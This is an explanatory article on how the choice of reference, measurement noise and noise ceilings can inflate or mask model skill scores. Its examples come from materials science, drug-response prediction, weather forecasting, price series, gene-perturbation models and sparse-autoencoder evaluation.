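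Some models still have a systematic error. *CrystalJev* measures, for 65 models from the leaderboard, how far below its competitors' energies a model must place a crystal's energy for the crystal to have an even chance of being stable. The distance should be zero. For models trained only on Materials Project data, it ranged from almost zero to 0.054 eV per atom. With the worst of these, a crystal placed 0.03 eV below its competitors is probably unstable. Part of this error might cancel if the model also predicted the competitors' energies, but none of it cancels when those energies are fixed DFT values. For models with larger training sets, the distance was at most 0.0022 eV.

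According to *FACTO* (2026), the leaderboard's default ranking combines F1 with two other scores, one for predicting the atomic arrangement and one for predicting how well the crystal conducts heat. F1 alone is more relevant to a chemist who only wants to find stable crystals.

### Cancer drugs

To find out which drugs work on which tumours, researchers expose cell lines (tumour cells kept growing in the laboratory) to many drugs. They often measure the response by the IC50, the drug concentration that cuts cell survival by half. Models predict the logarithm of the IC50 from the drug and the cell line's molecular profile, such as its gene expression.

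Drugs act at very different concentrations, so the obvious baseline is each drug's average IC50. The deviation is how much more or less sensitive a cell line is to the drug than average.

Heo (2026), in *Training distribution determines the ceiling of drug-blind cancer sensitivity prediction*, studied the prediction of responses to drugs that are absent from the training data. The correlation for published models has long stayed at about 0.51 over all pairs of drugs and cell lines. Heo compared these models with an oracle that is given each drug's average IC50 and predicts it for every cell line. The oracle reached a correlation of 0.837 without distinguishing between cell lines.

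No real model could match the oracle in this way, since nobody knows the average IC50 of an untested drug. Its score is useful because it reveals what the correlation mostly measures. Heo splits each response into the drug's mean and the cell line's departure from it, and shows that, approximately,

r (all pairs) ≈ w₁ × r (between drugs) + w₂ × r (within drugs)

The first correlation is between predicted and true drug means. The second is between predicted and true departures from those means. Each weight is the spread of the corresponding component (means or departures) in the true values times its spread in the predictions, divided by the product of the total spreads of the true values and the predictions.

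The oracle has a between-drug correlation of 1 and predicts no departures, so its score equals the spread of the drug means divided by the total spread. Drug means therefore account for 0.837², or about 70%, of the variance. An opposite oracle, which knew exactly how each cell line departs from a drug's mean but nothing about the means, would have a correlation of √0.30, or about 0.55. It would score little better than the published models, although it would identify perfectly which tumours are unusually sensitive to each drug.

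To help a doctor choose a patient's treatment, a model has to predict whether that patient's tumour responds to a drug more strongly than other tumours do. A model that has learned only each drug's average IC50 would rank the drugs in the same order for every patient. A low average IC50 also does not make a drug better, because doctors give different drugs at different doses, and a potent drug may also harm healthy tissue at low concentrations.

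Heo therefore also calculated the correlation separately for each drug and averaged the results. A linear model with no information about the drug reached 0.645, the same as a simple baseline that predicts each cell line's average sensitivity. That baseline scores well because some cell lines die easily whatever the drug. Two versions of the same laboratory screen agreed with each other at 0.754 on nine drugs, which gives a rough ceiling that both scores seem close to.

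Heo then gave the linear model information about how each drug works. The correlation over all pairs rose by 0.041, but the correlation within drugs did not change. The model had become better at predicting how potent a new drug is, but not at ranking cell lines. Using the same information to choose the training drugs did help for drugs that block EGFR, a protein that drives the growth of some tumours. Training only on other EGFR blockers raised the within-drug correlation from 0.425 to 0.799, which is above the rough ceiling estimated from only nine drugs.

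Bernett, Iversen and colleagues (2026), in *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval*, found that drug averages also explained most of the variation in a larger screen of 545 compounds and 886 cell lines. Predicting each drug's mean gave an R² of 0.675, and adding the cell line's mean raised it to 0.736. On a test set of random drug–cell line pairs, the neural network DIPK had an overall correlation of 0.91, but only 0.56 within drugs.

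They then subtracted both averages from the predictions and the true values. On unseen cell lines, R² fell to 0.11 for DIPK and 0.19 for a random forest, a much simpler method that averages many decision trees. On unseen tissues, it was below 0.08 for every model. For new drugs, no model did significantly better than the averages even before the subtraction. The benchmark includes only three published models, and its limited search for good settings may have disadvantaged neural networks.

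These results suggest that researchers should report several scores. In *The specification game*, Codice, Pancotti and colleagues (2025) propose one score over all pairs, one for each drug and one for each cell line.

### Weather

Anyone with an almanac can predict that July will be warmer than January and that Cairo will be warmer than Oslo. Forecasters therefore subtract the normal for the place and date before they calculate a correlation. The result is the anomaly correlation, which an earlier section defined. Here is an example with four places on one day, in degrees Celsius:

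| Place | Normal | Observed | Good forecast | Poor forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 33 | 32 | 28 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | −10 | −14 | −12 | −8 |

The poor forecast has the wrong sign in three of the four places. It predicts cooler weather than normal where it was hotter, and milder weather where it was colder. The correlations are:

| Prediction | Correlation of temperatures | Anomaly correlation |
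|---|---|---|
| Normal for the date | 0.994 | undefined |
| Good forecast | 0.997 | 0.87 |
| Poor forecast | 0.988 | −0.87 |

All three look excellent on temperature because the places differ by up to 47 degrees and the departures are at most 4. The anomaly correlation separates the good forecast from the poor one, but it ignores the size of the predicted departures, so a model could score highly on it and still underestimate every heatwave.

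Researchers have disagreed since 2026 about whether AI weather models do this. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) collected all the cases in 2020 in which the temperature or wind speed at a place broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The paper then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

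Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had a lower RMSE than HRES for temperature at most lead times, and all three AI models did better than HRES for wind at nearly all lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES did better at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, and the models predicted too few records. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating beyond the weather in their training data.

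Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, objected to the comparison. The three AI models learned by minimising squared error, so they predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme ones. HRES simulates one possible outcome, which can be extreme. Wessel and colleagues don't dispute that single-temperature forecasts from such AI models tend to understate record heat, but they dispute that this shows a failure to learn.

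They therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2, against the European centre's physics ensemble on land temperatures in 2022. The researchers used the Brier score to judge how well each ensemble predicted the chance of a heat record. This score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a skill score of 24% relative to the physics ensemble, and WeatherGen had 21%.

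Between 39 and 45% of the records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's share to 9 to 16%, so much of the gap came from an error that forecasters can fix. The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than the AI models.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and got mostly similar results. In forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles outperformed the physics ensemble by 18 to 34% on a score for record heat and by 34 to 41% for record cold. For wind, three were better by 16 to 19%, and the fourth, a small version of a larger model, was 29% worse.

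A model can score better on record heat without forecasting better when a record is broken. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from cases with no record, where it gave less probability to one occurring. Fewer false alarms are valuable, but a city preparing for unprecedented heat also needs an accurate forecast of how hot it will get. Scoring only the days when a record was broken is not a reliable way to test this, because it introduces a bias that a later section covers.

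The result also depends on which data researchers treat as the truth. Wessel and colleagues used two standard reconstructions of the weather in 2022, which contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records but had only 317,268 in common. The results were mixed when they treated the first as the truth, and the AI models were clearly better when they treated the second as the truth. The AI models were also better when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7 to 10% at 72 hours and 16 to 19% at 84 hours. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison of single forecasts, the ranking for temperature records also changed with the reference data, but HRES still had smaller errors on wind records whichever data they used.

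*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) scores single forecasts by the information they contain instead of by their raw values. On that measure, AI models have more potential accuracy than physics models for record-breaking events. This suggests that AI models have learned a good deal about extreme departures in heat and cold, even when their raw forecasts are too mild. The evidence for wind is less consistent.

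### Prices and other time series

Suppose a share price starts at 100 and rises or falls by 1 each day on the toss of a fair coin. This series is a random walk. No forecaster can predict its next step, so the best forecast for tomorrow is today's price.

This forecast is wrong by exactly 1 every day, but it has a very high R². Over n days, the variance of the price around its own average is about n/6 on average, so a typical R² is roughly 1 − 6/n:

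| Test period | R² on the price | R² on the daily change |
|---|---|---|
| 250 days | 0.976 | 0 |
| 2,500 days | 0.998 | 0 |

The forecast is equally useless to a trader in both rows. The score rises only because the price varies more over a longer period, which makes the fixed error smaller by comparison. On a graph, the forecasts are the price line shifted one day late, so they seem to follow the price closely.

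Subtracting today's price from both the outcome and the forecast turns the task into predicting the change. The forecast is then always zero and its R² is zero, but the RMSE is still 1.

A small R² on changes can still be valuable. Suppose a trader's signal gives the direction of the next move correctly 55% of the time. The expected change is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 in the direction of the signal, and predicting it lowers the MSE from 1 to 0.99. R² on the change is only 0.01, and over 250 days R² on the price rises from about 0.9760 to 0.9762. But following the signal gains the trader an average of 0.10 per share per day before costs, while always forecasting the last price gains nothing.

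Some forecasting benchmarks include a comparison with a naive forecast in their main score. For example, fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks that Amazon researchers released in 2025, uses a skill score measured against the seasonal naive forecast. A model that only copies last season's values scores 0, however high its R² on levels. A model can do well on average and still have no skill on prices, so a trader should check the score on price series separately.

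## When the reference is badly chosen

Skill scores, completeness and deviation scores are only as informative as the reference they use. For example, a share price model that beats the average price of the past ten years has shown almost nothing, because copying yesterday's price would beat that average too.

A reference can mislead if it differs from all the cases of interest in the same direction, because a model then gets credit for learning one common shift. It can also mislead if it contains measurement noise, which subtraction copies into both the prediction and the outcome. Or it may be so poor that almost any model beats it.

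### A control that differs from every treated case

Researchers who predict the effects of gene perturbations usually subtract the control profile. But perturbed cells often differ from control cells in ways that hardly depend on which gene the experiment targeted. For example, many perturbations stress cells, and stressed cells change the expression of many of the same genes.

Suppose the observed changes from control are the sum of three independent parts, each averaging zero across genes: a shift common to all perturbations (variance 2), an effect specific to this perturbation (variance 1) and noise (variance 1). The table gives the correlation between predicted and observed changes, first with the control profile as the reference and then with the average profile of perturbed cells.

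| What the model predicts | Change from control | Change from the perturbed average |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift only | 0.71 | undefined |
| Common shift, plus specific effects on the wrong genes | 0.58 | 0 |
| Common shift, plus half the variance of the specific effect | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Common shift and the whole specific effect | 0.87 | 0.71 |

A model that knows nothing about individual perturbations scores 0.71 on the change from control, and a perfect model scores only 0.87.

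Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, looked for common shifts in ten data sets covering five cell lines. They trained CPA, GEARS and scGPT on three quarters of the perturbations and tested them on the rest. Their baseline, the perturbed mean, predicts the average of all perturbed training cells for every perturbation. For single-gene perturbations, its predicted change from control correlated better with the measured change than any model's did, on every data set. On the 20 most responsive genes, it did about as well as the models or better, except on the data sets from one cancer study, where scGPT was better.

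The clearest common shift was in RPE1 cells, a line derived from the human retina. In this line, 46% of perturbed cells were in G1, the phase in which a cell grows before copying its DNA, compared with 25% of control cells. Many perturbations make chromosomes unstable, and RPE1 cells tend to respond by halting their division cycle, with the help of the protein p53. K562 cells lack working p53, and the phases of their perturbed and control cells differed much less. When the researchers discarded RPE1 cells until the phases of the two groups roughly matched, the models' scores fell significantly.

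Common shifts can also come from the choice of genes, because perturbing related genes tends to have similar effects. The Norman screen targeted genes involved in growth and the cell cycle, and another popular screen, by Adamson and colleagues, targeted genes that help the cell fold its proteins.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured the common shift as the cosine similarity between each perturbation's changes and the average change. It is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.76 for the Adamson data, 0.50 for the Norman data and 0.32 for a large K562 screen. Across the ten data sets, this average correlated with GEARS's score at 0.95 and with scGPT's at 0.91.

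That agreement is less surprising given that the cosine similarity is almost the same quantity as the perturbed mean's own score. The score is a correlation, which differs only in also subtracting the average across genes. The result therefore shows that GEARS and scGPT do well where the perturbed mean does well, but it doesn't rule out that they have learned something else.

Mejia and colleagues tested the cause more directly by changing the control. They generated 10,000 artificial data sets in which the gap between control cells and perturbed cells ranged from zero to twice the gap in the Norman data. The perturbed mean scored better on the change from control as the gap grew, with a correlation of 0.54. In two real data sets, they moved the control profile towards or away from the perturbed average and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.58. In the simulations, the gap was almost uncorrelated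 with the perturbed mean's MSE (0.04), as expected, since subtracting the same reference from both prediction and truth leaves MSE unchanged.

Both papers fix this by subtracting the average of the perturbed cells instead. In Systema, this lowered the average cosine similarity from 0.41 to −0.06. All methods then had low correlations on single genes, with scGPT marginally ahead. On pairs where neither gene appeared in the training data, only GEARS and scGPT avoided negative scores. The models had learned a little about specific perturbations, but far less than their scores against control suggested.

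The perturbed average has drawbacks of its own:

- It makes weak perturbations hard to score. Their profiles lie close to the average, so a few unusual cells can change the direction of the departure.
- The perturbed mean has no meaningful score, because its predicted departure is zero. In Systema it isn't exactly zero, since the baseline weights every cell equally and the reference weights every perturbation equally, but what remains is an accident of how many cells each perturbation has.
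- The average can leak information if it includes the test perturbation. With k unrelated perturbations of equal strength, each has a correlation of about 1/√k with their average, which is 0.32 for ten perturbations. Systema avoids this by averaging only training perturbations.

For these reasons Viñas Torné and colleagues also used centroid accuracy, the share of other perturbations whose true profiles are further from the prediction than the correct profile is. Most models barely beat the perturbed mean on this metric. scGPT did best, especially for genes that cells need to make proteins. It also partly distinguished perturbations that make chromosomes unstable from those that don't, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

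A common shift can still be real biology. If a biologist wants to know whether silencing a gene will slow cell division, a model that correctly predicts a slowdown for most genes is useful, and the control is the right reference. To choose among genes, she needs the differences between them, so the perturbed average is the better reference. Problems arise when researchers use the control as the reference and then draw conclusions about those differences. *CytoWave* (2026), for example, measures correlation on the change from control and describes this as isolating perturbation-specific responses. Subtracting the control removes each gene's ordinary level but leaves the common shift in place. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* uses the perturbed average as its reference and reports the size of the common shift for each data set.

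### Noise in the control

Even an unbiased control is an average over a limited number of cells, so it contains noise. Let c be a gene's true control level and c + η the measured one. The measured level after a perturbation is c + d + ε, where d is the effect and ε is noise, and a model predicts c + p. Subtracting the measured control from both gives

observed change = d + ε − η

predicted change = p − η

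Both contain −η, so they are correlated even if p has nothing to do with d. If all four quantities are unrelated across genes, the correlation is

r = σ_η² / √[(σ_p² + σ_η²)(σ_d² + σ_ε² + σ_η²)]

where each σ² is a variance across genes. This is the formula that explained the high correlation on whole profiles, with the noise in the control in place of the differences between genes. Subtracting the control removes most of the spurious agreement, and a noisy control puts some of it back.

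The next table shows the correlation for a model that predicts the true control level and no effect (p = 0). It assumes individual control cells and perturbed cells are equally noisy.

| Control cells per perturbed cell | Perturbation has no effect | Effect has twice the variance of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The first row is realistic. *PerturbDiff* (2026) uses an evaluation program that picks as many control cells as perturbed cells, and subtracts the same control cells from prediction and observation for every model. Using identical controls makes comparisons between models fairer in one respect, but also puts the same η in both the predicted and observed differences.

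The noise helps some models more than others. If a model adds its predicted change to the measured control, its prediction is c + η + p, and subtracting c + η leaves only p, without the shared noise. A baseline that ignores the control cells, such as the perturbed mean, gets the full benefit of the noise. Some of the baseline's lead over models like GEARS, which add a change to control cells, could therefore come from noise.

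Mejia and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation. The more control cells they used, the worse the perturbed mean scored, with a correlation of −0.64 in the Norman data and −0.74 in the K562 screen. The score changed little beyond about 1,000 control cells. Using more control cells reduces η but can't remove a real difference between control and perturbed cells.

In some experiments, the noise comes from the container rather than the cells. Tahoe-100M is a screen of about 380 drugs on about 50 cancer cell lines. For each drug and dose, the laboratory put all the cell lines into the same well, a small compartment in a plastic plate, and later used each cell's DNA to identify its line. Anything unusual about a well, such as slightly different handling, can affect all the lines in it.

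Huang (2026), in *Cell lines that share a well are not independent observations*, tested this with wells that received only a solvent. Each plate has two, and the difference between them contains no drug effect. The average difference of the other lines predicted a line's own difference with a median correlation of 0.70, so the lines are not independent. Solvent wells at the same positions on other plates predicted it with a correlation of 0.47, so part of the pattern depends on the position and part on the individual plate.

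Huang then predicted each line's drug response from the average response of the other lines, either in the same well or in a well on another plate with the same drug and dose. If wells did not matter, both predictions would be equally good. On two replicate plates, the same-well prediction was better by 0.23 when all the lines shared one solvent well as their control. When the predicted line and the other lines had different solvent wells as controls, the advantage fell to 0.08, so the shared control accounted for 0.15 of the 0.23.

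The remaining 0.08 probably understates the effect of the drug wells themselves, because the noise in single solvent wells lowers all the correlations. With the average of the plate's other treated wells as the reference, the lead was about 0.2. That average covers about 90 wells, so its noise can hardly affect the comparison.

Models can benefit in the same way if their inputs or training data come from the well they have to predict. Huang retrained several on data from one well and compared scores in that well with scores that used a replicate:

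| Predictor | Same well | Replicate well |
|---|---|---|
| Average response of the other lines | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| BioPert | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Molina–Zhang transfer model | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Rhaister | 0.93 | 0.65 |

Rhaister's figures use a different measure from the others. Huang estimated that a prediction using nothing from the scored plate could reach at most about 0.82 on that measure, so a prediction that scores 0.93 must use something particular to that plate.

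Scoring a model against wells that supplied neither its inputs nor its training data fixes this. That is often impossible with Tahoe-100M, because the laboratory measured most combinations of drug and dose only once. Huang's estimates come mainly from the two repeated plates, where a difference in dosing could explain part of the gap. The solvent wells are stronger evidence that the well effect exists, because they contain no drug.

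### A reference that almost anything beats

Researchers who study how language models work have met a third problem. They use sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to interpret. To check how much the rewriting loses, they put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the network and measure how well the network still predicts the next word. A common score is

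Loss recovered = (loss with the activity deleted − loss with the reconstruction) / (loss with the activity deleted − original loss)

Loss recovered has the same form as completeness. Its baseline is the network with the activity deleted, and the untouched network takes the place of the noise floor. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains that a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an autoencoder that always outputs zero scores 0%.

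Deleting the activity can damage the network so badly that the denominator of loss recovered becomes very large. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, the loss after deletion is 12.0 and the loss with the autoencoder's reconstruction is 2.2. Loss recovered is then 9.8/10, or 98%. If the reference were instead a crude reconstruction with a loss of 2.5, the same autoencoder would recover only 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

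A well-known example is the autoencoder with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that it recovered 98.2% of the loss, but that GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The paper recommends the second comparison because its reference is a working language model.

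Researchers kept using deletion anyway. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, defines loss recovered this way. But it also tests how useful the features are, and it treats a good trade-off between fidelity and sparsity as necessary but not sufficient. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows why the extra tests matter. In one set of autoencoders, loss recovered ranged only from 0.979 to 0.997, while the average number of active features per input ranged from 107 to about 1,930 and an interpretability score from 0.65 to 0.84.

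The narrow range also hides a difference in what loss recovered is meant to measure. An autoencoder that scores 0.979 adds 0.021 of the deletion loss, while one that scores 0.997 adds 0.003, about a seventh as much. Reporting the added loss directly would make this difference visible.

An autoencoder that has learned less is a harder reference to beat. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with versions in which part of the autoencoder keeps its random starting values. The fully trained ones reconstructed the activity significantly better in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better in only 21 of 30 on a test of whether single features identify concepts, and in 20 of 30 on a test of editing the network's behaviour. Each version had only three training runs, so some real differences may have gone undetected. Even so, these comparisons are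 much more informative than a score of 98% against deletion.

The same problem affects scientific papers that introduce a new deep-learning model and compare it only with weak alternatives. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, collected 36 prediction tasks from papers in Nature, Science, Cell and related journals. They asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 to build a reasonable baseline for each, using one script that ran for at most 30 minutes without pretrained models or graphics processors. They then computed

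Simple baseline strength = (baseline's score − trivial predictor's score) / (deep-learning model's score − trivial predictor's score)

A baseline's strength is 0% if it does no better than a trivial predictor (a constant or a fixed rule, such as always naming the most common class) and 100% if it matches the published model. Over the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published model in 12 tasks. In six tasks it recovered less than half of the published model's gain over the trivial predictor, and all six involved raw sequences, structures or atomic coordinates.

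This measure also depends on its reference. If the published model is right 90% of the time, the baseline 88% and the trivial predictor 50%, the strength is 0.38/0.40, or 95%. If the trivial predictor is right 86% of the time, the strength falls to 50%. The median of 95.5% could therefore partly reflect very weak trivial predictors. The count of 12 does not depend on the trivial predictor, because a baseline that scores at least as well as the published model always has a strength of at least 100%.

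Other features of the study probably inflate the results. The instructions the AI could read often stated the published score, and it may have seen some of the data sets or papers in training. The baselines also weren't always simple, since 47 of the 157 scripts that produced a score used a neural-network library. Counting failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged. Such a baseline is a good test of whether a published model was worth its complexity, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to learn the deviation, because the baseline may have learned it too.

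### Checking the measures with known answers

Several benchmarks, including that of Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, have found that deep-learning models do not beat simple rules at predicting the effects of gene perturbations. Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, attribute these findings largely to the measures the benchmarks used. They argue that researchers should first test each measure on predictions of known quality, much as a laboratory tests a new assay on samples with and without the substance it should detect.

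Mejia and colleagues had used this approach earlier the same year. Their negative controls are the average control profile and the average perturbed profile, neither of which contains information about a specific perturbation. Their positive control is a technical duplicate: they split the cells that received one perturbation into random halves and use the average of one half to predict the other. A good measure should give the duplicate a much better score than the negative controls.

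Plain MSE failed this test on the K562 screen, where each perturbation had 64 cells. The duplicate had the worst MSE of all the predictors, although it was the only one that contained a measurement of the right perturbation.

Suppose a gene's expression varies between cells with variance σ². The average of 32 cells then has noise variance v = σ²/32. Both halves contain this noise, so the duplicate's MSE is 2v. The perturbed average comes from thousands of cells and has almost no noise, so its MSE is v plus the average squared effect of the perturbation. Most genes barely respond to most perturbations, so the average squared effect over thousands of genes can easily be smaller than v, in which case the duplicate has the higher MSE.

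Losing to the average on MSE is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned nothing, since even a duplicate experiment can lose. MSE can still detect the information in the duplicate once its noise is reduced, though the improvement over the average is small. If the average squared effect is v/2, the duplicate's MSE is 2v and the average's is 1.5v. Shrinking the duplicate's departures from the average to a third of their size lowers its MSE to 1.33v, below both.

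Mejia and colleagues propose the weighted MSE described earlier as a remedy. They tested it by correcting the perturbed average's values for the 25 most distinctive of 8,192 genes. This correction changed weighted MSE much more than plain MSE. Under weighted MSE, the duplicate ranked first, the perturbed average second and the control average last.

Miller and colleagues extended the test to 14 data sets and 13 measures. They introduced a positive control called the interpolated duplicate and a score for how well calibrated a measure is. MSE and correlation on the change from control were often poorly calibrated, while weighted and rank-based measures were consistently well calibrated. On the well-calibrated measures, deep-learning models outperformed the mean, control and linear baselines, and in some cases even the additive rule for pairs of genes.

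The drawback of the weights is that they come from the test perturbation's own data. A gene's weight is roughly proportional to the square of a statistic for how distinctive its change is, so a gene with a tenth of the top value gets about a hundredth of the top weight. A model is penalized only slightly for each large change it wrongly predicts in such genes. These false alarms would matter to a biologist who plans to follow up the genes a model flags.

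The positive control may also be too good. Two halves of the same cells share anything unusual about that experiment. In Tahoe-100M, the halves of a well agreed at 0.80 to 0.94 after a correction for their size, but two separate wells with the same drug agreed at only about 0.5 to 0.6. Huang notes a similar problem in CRISPR screens, where cells with the same perturbation descend from a few original cells. A measure that separates the duplicate from the average could do so partly because of these shared quirks.

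*AmbiModBench* (2026) varies the method by using separate groups of cells for the prediction and the test. For each of 490 perturbations, it blends the average response with an independent measurement, in proportions from all average to all measurement, and checks how each score changes. It also shuffles the gene labels in the prediction. This cannot lower scores that compare only the overall distribution of values, because they don't depend on which gene has which value.

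### Do the models beat the average after all?

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller and colleagues claim that deep-learning models beat *uninformative* baselines. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' strongest result concerned the additive rule, which is quite informative, and Miller and colleagues report that models beat this rule only in some cases.

Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), two of the researchers behind the negative result, accept part of the criticism in their November slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*. They list common shifts as a weakness of correlation on the change from control, and note that noise can dominate the signal when a score covers all genes. They also list objections to the alternatives, namely that it is unclear what a good baseline is when the perturbed average is the reference, and that a score covering only responsive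 genes contains no negative examples. For training, they suggest MSE on highly expressed genes, and they would like to see models predict outcomes such as cell growth or immune cell exhaustion.

Further tests confirm that the measure matters but don't settle who is right. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) reports that models of the effects of unfamiliar drugs rank differently depending on the measure. In the broadest recent comparison, *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on data from seven studies. Three of the nine are fairly simple reference models, including one that adds a learned shift to the control.

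They first tested the models on cells unlike those in the training data, holding out cancer cell lines whose control cells looked different from the training lines rather than choosing lines at random. On average, correlation on the change from control fell by just 3%. There was a 21% drop in the overlap between the 50 genes that the models predicted would respond most and the 50 that did. A reader who saw only the correlation would conclude that the models handled unfamiliar cells almost as well as familiar ones.

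The contrast was starker in a test on immune cells from eight people, where all nine models had a correlation above 0.9 but an overlap of only about 0.35 on the top 50 genes. The only treatment was the immune signal interferon beta, so a model could do well on correlation by learning the response that the donors share.

MSE could also be misleading. When Mao and colleagues held out genes whose proteins were unlike those in the training data, average MSE improved by about 10%, while overlap on the top 50 genes fell by 23%. For new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of the responsive genes, but their predicted responses were less than 30% of the true size. A third model predicted about the right overall size, but the correct direction only 49% of the time. No model ranked first on every type of task, and the simple reference models stayed competitive.

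VCBench can't show whether deep-learning models beat an uninformative baseline, because none of its nine models is a plain average and it does not use Mejia and colleagues' weighted measures. It does provide evidence that a single score, even a well-calibrated one, can hide the failure a particular user cares about.

On the evidence so far, the critics have shown that high correlations on the change from control are poor evidence that a model has learned about specific perturbations, and Miller and colleagues have shown that losing to an average on unweighted MSE is poor evidence that it has learned nothing. Neither result measures how large the models' advantage is for a biologist choosing an experiment. Systema's centroid accuracy, a ranking measure of the kind Miller and colleagues favour, suggests that this advantage was still small for the models of 2025 on genes nobody has perturbed.

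## Noise, pooling, selection and optimisation

A relative score can mislead even when its reference is sensible. The measurements may be noisy, researchers may divide, average or select in ways that distort the result, and competitors may optimise the score instead of what it is meant to measure.

### Noise ceilings

Subtracting the baseline removes most of the variation in the outcomes but none of the noise. In the worked example, the noise limited even the perfect model's correlation with the observed departures to 0.82. The limit is lower when effects are weak. If the deviation had a variance of 0.1 instead of 2, the perfect model's correlation would be only √(0.1/1.1), or 0.30, and a reader might dismiss the model as a failure.

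The usual remedy is a noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given the noise in the measurements. If researchers measure the same departures twice with independent noise, the two sets of measurements correlate at 2/3, or 0.67, because signal makes up two of the three units of variance in each. This correlation is the reliability. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so its correlation with either set is higher, at the square root of the reliability, √0.67 = 0.82.

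Often there is only one experiment, and researchers split its data into halves. Each half then has twice the noise variance, so the halves correlate at only 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. The Spearman–Brown formula converts this to the reliability of the full data:

Reliability = 2 × 0.50 / (1 + 0.50) = 0.67

Without these steps, using 0.50 as the ceiling would make models B and C, with correlations of 0.58, appear to exceed the highest possible score. The same mistake is easy to make with the cancer drug screens, where two versions of one screen had a within-drug correlation of 0.754 and a model trained on similar drugs scored 0.799. If the two versions are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the ceiling is √0.754, or about 0.87, and the model's score is below it.

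A ceiling can show where a model still has room to improve. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation* (Fawkes, Hodgson and Hartford, 2026) tested a very simple predictor of gene perturbations, which looks up related genes in biological databases and averages their measured effects. The paper estimated the ceiling by splitting each perturbation's cells in half and correcting for sample size. The predictor came very close to the ceiling for 60% of genes. The worst-predicted 10% accounted for about a third of the remaining gap, and the next 30% for the rest. The poorly predicted genes tended to have weak effects.

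Other researchers report the score as a share of the ceiling. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind and its partners that learns departures from the average response. Over 32 test settings, CellGemma recovered 49% of the achievable signal, while the average response itself recovered 33%. CellGemma therefore closes (49 − 33)/(100 − 33), or about a quarter, of the gap between this baseline and the ceiling.

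The correction fails when the reliability is close to zero. Suppose a model's correlation with a weak effect is 0.20 and the true reliability is 0.05. The corrected correlation should be 0.20/√0.05 = 0.89. But researchers only have an estimate of the reliability:

| Estimated reliability | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 |
| −0.01 | undefined |

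Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two scores of how hard each training image is for a neural network, within each of the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 image set. Both scores change when the network is retrained, and the standard correction for this noise divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. With two training runs, the corrected correlation was above 1 in absolute value in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was about 24,000.

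Estimating the reliability from separate runs does not fix this. Li and Ni prove that the correction's mean squared error is still infinite among cases where both estimates are positive. The squared correction contains 1 divided by the estimated reliability. If that estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, the average of its inverse is infinite, because values just above zero contribute without limit.

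Their remedy is to correct only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by an upper confidence bound instead of the estimate. In simulations with 50 cases and a reliability of 0.2, this rule made no correction 87% of the time and left the error about the same. With 500 cases, it cut the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. An uncorrected correlation is known to be too low, but that is better than an impossible one.

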